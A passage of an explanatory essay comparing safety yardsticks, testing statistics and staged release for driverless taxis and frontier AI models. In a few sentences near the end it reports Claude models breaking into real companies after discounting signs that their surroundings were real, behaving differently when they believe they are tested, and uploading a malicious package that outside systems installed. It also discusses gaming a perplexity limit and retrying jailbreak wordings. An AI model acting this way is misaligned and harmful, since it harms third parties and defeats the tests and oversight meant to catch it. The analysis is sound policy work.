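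The principle leaves a lot to judgement. As Behrens and Özcan point out, the British nuclear regulator has to assess each case individually, and risk reduction can look different between facilities. The operator also supplies most of the figures for cost and benefit. If nobody could find an affordable way to make a very dangerous system safer, it could still run under ALARP alone, so British regulators combine ALARP with the limit of 1 in 10,000.

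For frontier models, there is often no estimate of a safeguard's benefits to weigh against its costs. Nobody can say how many deaths a monitoring system prevents, even when its developer knows what it costs. Developers may also count customers lost to a rival as part of a safeguard's cost, and a regulator would have to decide whether to accept that.

### At least as good as what it replaces

French railways use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. In 2021 France adopted a similar requirement for automated road transport.

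If human-driven taxis are the comparison, the fleet passes with 5 deaths against 12. The word "overall" lets engineers accept more of one kind of accident in exchange for fewer of another. This freedom is useful, because a new signalling system may have failures that the old one couldn't have, but it also means the three wheelchair deaths make no difference to the result.

The rule becomes stricter as technology improves. Once the fleet is in service, the next fleet has to match its 5 deaths instead of the drivers' 12. But the rule doesn't require anyone to improve on the old system, and it offers little help when no comparable system exists. A railway engineer can compare a new signalling system with the record of the previous one, but no earlier product did everything a frontier model does.

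### Comparison with a human driver

The human benchmark works like the French rule, except that the comparison is always with a person. The UN rules for automated driving and Britain's draft principles both use it. Its supporters say people understand it easily and already accept the risk from human drivers. But human drivers vary greatly, so a regulator has to specify which drivers to use for the comparison.

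According to the Department for Transport, the Law Commissions considered three versions:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. The taxis beat the average, with 5 deaths against 12. They fail the fault-free version, which allows no deaths that are the car's fault, because the car is at fault in all three wheelchair deaths.

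To apply the competent and careful version, somebody has to estimate how many deaths such drivers would cause. Suppose that drunk, tired, speeding or distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and cause 8 of the 12 deaths. The other drivers then cause 4 deaths in 900 million miles, or about 4.4 per billion, and the taxis, at 5 per billion, narrowly fail. If the bad drivers caused only 6 of the deaths, the rate for the others would be about 6.7 per billion and the taxis would pass. The result depends on how police officers and statisticians classify a few crashes, and the Department for Transport warns that some British police forces have had problems recording collisions.

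Partly for this reason, the department plans to judge the cars' behaviour before they go on the road. It expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers collectively. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems, and its model is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

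The taxis clearly fail a test of behaviour, since a careful driver sees a person in a wheelchair. But such a test could also miss dangers that have no human equivalent if examiners look only for the mistakes human learners make. The Department for Transport accepts that automated vehicles may drive in ways that look and feel different to a human, and that this may create new risks.

### Safer overall, worse for some

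Something like the wheelchair case has already happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. An attentive person would very probably have realised somebody was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

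People who count only total deaths say that a regulator should tolerate such failures if the machine saves more lives than it takes. Human drivers also fail in ways that machines don't, such as falling asleep, and people may tolerate those failures only because they are used to them. If the regulator suspends the imaginary taxis for a month while engineers install the software change, human drivers will cause one death on average, compared with 5/12, or about 0.4, if the taxis keep running.

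But 0.25 of those 0.4 deaths would be among wheelchair users, who would face almost none of this risk from human drivers. They would be put at greater risk to make everybody else safer, without having agreed to it. Britain's draft principles would rule this out as a disproportionate increase in risk for one group. An unfamiliar failure also suggests there may be others. If the detector misses wheelchairs, it may also miss mobility scooters or children on sledges, and nobody will know until someone checks or gets hurt.

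The operator could reduce the conflict by making the cars drive very slowly near crossings until the change is ready. If it can't, there is a fairly strong case for letting them run for another month, but a very weak one for letting them run another year without the change.

### Risk compared with a baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. For the taxis, the obvious baseline is human driving, on which they prevent 7 deaths a year. That figure assumes that people would otherwise have driven all billion miles. But cheap taxis also attract people who would have stayed at home, and those trips don't replace any human driving. If only 300 million of the miles replace human driving, human drivers would have caused 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 deaths on them, and the taxis, which cause 5 in total, add 1.4. On balance, the taxis prevent deaths only if more than 5/12 of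 their miles, about 42%, replace human driving.

The table shows how the fleet does on each yardstick, using the figures above.

| Yardstick | Before the software change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion per hour for each failure | Fails, 75 times over | Fails, at least 25 times over |
| No more than 1 in 10,000 per year for any person | Fails for wheelchair users | Passes |
| ALARP | Fails | Passes if no other reasonable measure remains |
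| Overall at least as good as human-driven taxis | Passes | Passes |
| Safer than the average driver | Passes | Passes |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver, by deaths | Fails narrowly (5 against 4.4) | Passes (2 against 4.4) |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver, by behaviour | Fails | Passes if the cars have no similar fault |
| Adds no deaths to the baseline | Passes if at least 42% of miles replace human driving | Passes if at least 17% do |

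An operator who saw these results before choosing a yardstick could pick one that the fleet passes, and a campaigner against driverless cars could pick the aviation limit. This is a good reason to set the criterion before anyone knows the results.

In debates about frontier models, marginal risk is popular with defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should compare such models with what people could already do with existing technology. Instructions for making a poison are a smaller concern if they are also in a library book. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how to measure the difference. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often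 each group succeeds.

A limit on added risk lets total risk keep growing if each newly released model becomes part of the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and a developer may release any model that adds no more than 3 percentage points to the success rate with the best available tools. The first model raises the rate to 12% and passes. The next developer then starts from 12%, reaches 14% and passes too. After ten such releases, 30% of novices succeed, three times the original rate, although every developer followed the rule. OpenAI's 2025 provision for adjusting its requirements after a rival's risky release could have a similar effect.

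Keeping the baseline at 10% would stop this at the second model, which is 4 points above it. That model's developer could fairly object that withholding it would prevent little harm, since an almost equally capable model is already on the market. That is true of one release, but ten developers can each make the same objection in turn. So someone other than the developers, such as a government institute, has to track the total increase and be able to set a limit on it.

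### Why thresholds measure ability

Safety engineers usually define risk by how probable harm to people is and how severe it would be, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Capability thresholds measure ability instead. A simple formula for deliberate misuse shows the difference:

expected attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help makes an attempt succeed.

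If 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, 1% get past the model's safeguards, and the model's help turns one failure in 200 into a success, the expected number of extra attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If ten times as many people try, it is one every two years, although the model's ability hasn't changed. Multiplying the yearly rate by deaths per attack would give the expected harm.

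Before release, testers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker and, less reliably, how well its safeguards would hold. Nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, and there have been too few attacks to base an estimate on, so developers set their thresholds on the model's abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they choose abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. Choosing them requires a judgement about harm, although the later test measures only ability.

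Capability thresholds depend on good tests, as Open Philanthropy stressed when it invited proposals for better ones. They also treat very different uses alike. A model that reaches a threshold for hacking is much less dangerous when only 50 approved security engineers can use it than when anyone can, so a threshold makes sense only together with rules on safeguards and access. Capability thresholds don't help with the taxis, because the cars are dangerous when they lack an ability.

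### Adding up different kinds of risk

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of risk from frontier models and that developers prove they stay below it. As an illustration, it suggests keeping the chance of a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000, with the same limit for cyberattacks, widespread loss of control and other major threats to national security. Its other example limits are 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock or an extreme concentration of power.

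Adding the eight limits gives

4/100,000 + 2/10,000 + 2/1,000 = 0.00224,

so a developer that only just met every limit could face a chance of up to about 1 in 450 that at least one of the events would happen. Nearly all of that comes from economic shocks and concentrated power. If researchers eliminated the risk of losing control, which could include human extinction, the total would fall only to 0.00223. A plain sum treats extinction and a recession as equally bad.

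A regulator could give each kind of harm a weight, but it would then have to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, and how either compares with a rigged election. The risks are also connected. A large cyberattack might be how people lose control of a system, in which case a weighted total would count the same disaster twice. A safeguard can also reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, a model that refuses all questions about hacking can't help people defend against it.

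Setting a separate limit for each risk avoids weighting the risks in a sum, but the limits still imply weights. *Affirmative safety* allows an economic shock a hundred times the probability of a biological attack, which already compares the two. Its table also gives no period for the probabilities, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than the same probability per century.

### A limit on perplexity

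On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become compared with people. Under the two principles described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

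The reasoning differs from that behind most capability thresholds, which address particular dangers such as hacking. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as arguing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". By this argument, a developer might have to stop even if nobody could name the harm its model would do.

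Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, sees modern AI mostly as a way of harnessing what a model learns when it trains to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. The model reads a text it has not trained on and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, then

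loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is ln 4 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would forbid models with a perplexity below some value.

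An advantage of loss is that it keeps changing as models improve, whereas many tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. It can also show when progress speeds up or slows down. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen data from the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

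The proposal is still only an outline. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

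Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

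Outsiders can't easily check these scores. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index combines hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its results can't be compared directly with those of the public index it grew out of. But the general point isn't in dispute, since Pachocki also listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while it remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would spot that trick, but subtler versions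 would take skilled auditors to catch, and they would need to read the training code and data. Even they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was cheating or a new idea.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's reply also said that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues worry about this too, because someone could leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit loosened.

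They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think its gaps are a reason to add further limits, and that a shared standard that developers can amend is better than none. Kaplan would also keep limits and add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Kaplan's case against using loss alone seems convincing, since the GPT-4.5 and o3 example shows the mistake a limit should avoid. But measuring overall ability after training brings back two problems with ordinary tests. Models outgrow them, and careless testers can make a limit too easy to stay below. A developer would find it harder to get around both kinds of limit than either one alone.

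### What evidence can settle

Some of the disagreement about yardsticks is factual. Better crash records would show how many deaths careful drivers cause, and whether cars that pass a behavioural test have fewer crashes. If they don't, the British approach loses much of its justification. Travel surveys could show how many taxi miles replace human driving.

For frontier models, researchers could compare scores on dangerous-capability tests with the harm models cause after release. If models above a threshold cause no more harm than those below it, the threshold is in the wrong place or the test measures the wrong ability. Safeguards complicate the comparison because developers add them to the highest-scoring models. Developers could test the perplexity proposal by measuring their models' perplexity on one shared set of texts and publishing the results beside scores on the same hacking and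 biology tests. Kaplan's examples involve only a few models, all from OpenAI, and a larger set would show how often ranking models by loss gives the wrong order.

None of this would settle whether the city should accept three more deaths among wheelchair users in exchange for ten fewer among everybody else. Even if both numbers were right, people would still disagree. The same goes for how much an operator should spend to prevent a death, and for whether the acceptable probability of an economic shock can be a hundred times that of a biological attack. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to make the largest of these judgements, which is how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

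## Proof before release or learning from use

Whatever standard a city chooses for its taxis, someone has to find out whether they meet it. Some people want the developer to show this before the public encounters the system. Others say that tests can't show it for rare failures, so the only way to learn how often a system kills people is to use it. The arithmetic of testing mostly supports the second view, but that doesn't mean developers should release systems and wait for accidents.

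### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of trials, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with rate p would get through them at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1/20.

For small p, this gives

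n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

A limit of 7% missed pedestrians is easy to test by this rule, because the detector passes if it finds about 43 randomly chosen pedestrians in a row. Testing aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the system, running day and night, about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies about 340 years.

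Deaths on the road fall between these cases. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

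Answering harder questions takes more driving. The table gives the figures at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving must show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers' (no failures allowed) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
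| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car companies reached their figures of billions of miles with a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. The objection matters most for cars that are much safer than human drivers, which need fewer miles to prove it. By an exact calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human one would have about an 87% chance of showing within 580 million miles that it is safer than human drivers, though nobody knows at the start how much safer the cars are.

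### What other evidence can add

Engineers have long hoped to avoid such enormous tests by fixing each fault as it appears, plotting how fast the failure rate falls, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this at NASA with data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability required of critical aircraft software, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

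Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and two detectors trained on the same pictures could easily fail on the same inputs.

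Butler and Finelli concluded that developers must either greatly loosen the reliability requirement or give up measuring by experiment whether software meets it. They made an exception for software that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run quickly. A program that handles one input a day might take just over a year to test. The exception does not cover a pedestrian detector, which handles many pictures a second.

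In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much evidence from before the test could contribute. In a simple case of their formula, earlier evidence is worth b hours of running without a failure. If the system then runs for t more hours without failing, the median time to its next failure is

b + t.

With no earlier evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after the same test, an engineer must start with evidence equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what the engineer already believed.

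Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify so strong a belief, and found each kind too weak:

- A developer's record helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one in 12 chance of failure, and that assumes the new project resembles the old ones.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For a detector the difficulty is worse, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.
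- Making small changes to a trusted design works well for bridges, but a software fix can introduce a new fault. In some large systems, a further fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

One proposal was to design the rest of the system so that no one has to rely on the software so heavily. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow anyone to assume that protective software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to provide any further reliability required. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and testers can run that many.

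Littlewood and Strigini were more critical of aviation, where no failure probability is required for software. They complained that this amounts to requiring a very low probability and then accepting other evidence that is insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later standard still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

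In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their earlier message still held, although fast computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also thought regulators could set a looser requirement for a system's early years, provided everyone treated this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Openly loosening the requirement seems more honest than overstating the evidence to meet a stricter one.

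### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence from use comes from Waymo's robotaxis. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo later put the reduction at 95%, based on 271.3 million miles to the end of June in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The later figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo was lucky and its cars would normally have had 8, the reduction would still be 86%.

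Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93. These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault.

There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock required slightly more miles than that even from a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths and doesn't report them separately. Instead, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the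 driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulator is.

Waymo calculated the crash reductions itself. It counts its crashes using reports that American law requires it to file, lets anyone download the data, and uses peer-reviewed methods. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, in a comment Waymo published, says that consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions and that the methods pay significant attention to differences between human and Waymo data. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent car models, so newer brakes and airbags can't explain most of the difference.

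Other outsiders are more reserved. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, that severe crashes are few, and that critics want more independent evaluations. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that public crash reports leave out mileage, so outsiders can check the number of crashes but need Waymo for the miles driven.

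The comparison also excludes motorways, covers no city with much snow, doesn't adjust for time of day, and includes drunk drivers in its human benchmark. The safety engineer Phil Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the human crash rate is hard to estimate and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one. But even if Waymo's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, human drivers would still have had about 29 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's 3. On the streets where they operate, Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people than human drivers do.

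### Every update changes the system

Waymo's figures combine all the versions of its software since driverless service began. Koopman points out that each update may invalidate earlier experience. A passenger rides with the latest version, which may have driven very little.

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose it released a new version every week and counted only that version's miles. Human drivers would have about 15 crashes with injuries in 4 million miles, and Waymo usually has about 3, so a version as bad as a human driver would probably stand out within a week. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks, to show it was safer than they are. For deaths it would need 275 million miles, which would take well over a year, and Waymo would have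 released dozens of newer versions by then.

Most of what the cars do carries over after an update, so starting again from zero each time is too strict. But a bad fix can undo years of progress, so the sensible course is to test each update against the old version on a large set of recorded and simulated situations, then watch minor crashes closely in the first weeks. The FDA's change plans for medical devices, which set the tests for an update in advance, are based on the same reasoning.

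Waymo has more experience of learning from use than any other company, but it still decides before release whether a new version is safe enough, based on an argument called a safety case. It treats its crash record as a later check on its methods, not as proof that a new version is safe enough.

### Why tests of general-purpose models transfer poorly

The 3/p rule works only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program has no single reliability, since the same operating system may fail far more often at one site than at another. They knew of no way to use results from one setting to predict reliability in another. A carmaker can at least describe the roads, speeds and weather its cars will meet.

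Nobody can prove before release that a frontier model is reliable. Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's abilities depend on the wording of requests, the tools it can use and the other systems it works with. A model that can only answer questions in a test might later have a web browser, a company's passwords and permission to run code. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

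Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a model and find no dangerous answer. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar conversations would produce one. If users hold 10 million conversations a day, up to 10,000 a day could still produce a dangerous answer. The rate could be higher if users write in languages the testers didn't try, or talk to the model for hours when the testers stopped after five minutes.

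Attackers make failures more likely because they don't choose their requests at random. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings, each with a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When one wording works, others can copy it, and the failure rate jumps even though the model hasn't changed.

A model may also behave differently when it believes it is in a test. The Claude models that broke into real companies did so partly because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and Anthropic's earlier tests had not detected this. Tests of such models are therefore better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

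A developer can narrow the gap by making a more limited safety claim. In an illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and must write a new case if actual improvements exceed what it expected. This approach requires someone to forecast a year of improvements by outsiders and to notice when the forecast is wrong.

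### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Safety cases use argument to connect test results to actual use, so their value depends on how good the argument is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who had tested the 27 versions with Knight, criticized the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection was confirmation bias. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away contrary evidence. She wanted them to look instead for ways the system could cause harm, early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

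One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the older method, fixed design rules, had failed too. Buhl and colleagues recount that safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed rules did not encourage companies to examine their own systems thoroughly. For frontier models, nobody yet knows what the fixed rules should be. Buhl and colleagues also say that the nature of the risks makes it hard to produce evidence on whether safety cases work. Haddon-Cave wanted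 to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and call them "risk cases".

Leveson seems right about the bias, especially when the people writing the safety case need approval to ship a product and the reviewers have only a few days. A developer can reduce it by paying a separate team to write the opposing case. Developers can also use a safety case's assumptions as a list of things to monitor after release, a use Leveson gave less weight to. OpenAI's safety case in September wrongly assumed that its model could not reach the internet, but monitoring for internet access caught the mistake within minutes.

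### The cost of waiting

While a machine learning system undergoes more testing, people keep using what it would replace. For self-driving cars, that is human drivers, who killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2016. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more people might die if self-driving cars were held to a strict standard. They compared releasing the cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they explored.

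They examined 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

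The difference is 520,000 lives, but very few of those are saved because the early cars are 10% safer. If such cars drove 5% of all miles in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 people a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save about 26,600 a year. Early release saves more lives because the cars become nearly perfect five years sooner, and because people have already been buying them for 20 years when the strict policy allows the first sales.

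So the result depends heavily on the assumption that use makes the cars improve faster. Kalra compared them to teenage drivers, who need time on the road to become good. RAND says its model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will improve or how quickly people will adopt them. People using the model enter those figures, and it calculates the resulting deaths. If the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible, waiting would cause few or no additional deaths.

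Critics can now cite Waymo as an apparent example of rapid improvement without widespread use. It reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. But Waymo's cars drove those miles on public roads, and they seem to have improved along the way. An older example on Waymo's page gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. The latest figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million, so the later 200 million miles had about 46, roughly half the earlier rate. New equipment, different streets or changes in counting could explain some of the fall.

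Waymo began with a limited service and expanded it over several years, so its history supports neither of the policies that Kalra and Groves compared. Kalra and Paddock had recommended something similar in 2016, when they called for pilot studies and for regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The model also leaves out public anger. Groves told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, that if people were unprepared for deaths, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right answer probably lay between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, and said that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.)

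### What early use revealed

The Cruise crash of October 2023, in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, tested both arguments. Cruise updated the software in 950 cars and told federal regulators that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering such a crash in road tests. It had driven about 5 million without a human at the wheel. Road testing alone would probably never have found the fault, though an engineer might have thought to ask how the car would respond to a person trapped underneath it.

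Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator did not mention the dragging. The company later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty, and a $500,000 fine to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. The crash and the concealment had helped end the company's taxi business. Groves had feared that the whole technology might be put on hold, but it was not, and Waymo kept expanding.

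In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to correct their software, but the district reported more illegal passes after the update.

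In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, its car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact. NHTSA opened another investigation, this time into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously outside a school at drop-off time.

A self-driving car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash figures. This illustrates Koopman's point that safety involves more than overall crash rates, because risks can be concentrated in particular places or fall on particular people. Human drivers in the United States also pass stopped school buses millions of times a year, and nobody has published a fair comparison of the rates. Unlike human drivers, all of a company's cars can be corrected at once, but the Austin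 cases suggest that a correction may take several attempts, leaving children at risk in the meantime.

### When learning from use is defensible

Learning from use is defensible when the possible harm is limited, somebody will detect any harm that occurs, the developer can withdraw the system, and someone has the power to order a halt. Driverless taxis can meet these conditions if the operator expands in stages.

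Suppose a fleet has driven m million miles without a serious injury. By the 3/p rule, its rate is probably no worse than 3/m per million miles. If the next stage is also m million miles long, the city should expect at most about three serious crashes, even at that rate. A city willing to accept that risk could let the total distance double at each stage, from 3 million miles with safety drivers to 6 million, then 12 million, then 24 million. A clean record at 24 million miles would show that the cars have a lower rate of serious injuries than human drivers. A serious crash or a major software change would send the fleet back a stage.

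The city's residents or their representatives should choose the number, three in this example, since they bear the risk while the company learns. No such rule works if a single failure could kill thousands of people, because the harm would be done before anyone could learn from it. For those failures, a developer has to rely on arguments made beforehand, keep the system away from anything it could badly damage, or not use it.

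Frontier models meet the conditions less often than taxis do. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing a small version first and the full one nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But people had downloaded each version, so OpenAI could not have recalled any of them. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can start with a few hundred approved users, watch what they do, and cut off access if something goes wrong. This works for faults that appear quickly, such as a model deleting users' files, but works poorly for harm that spreads beyond the developer's reach. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, 15 outside systems installed it, and stopping the model would not have removed the package from any of them.

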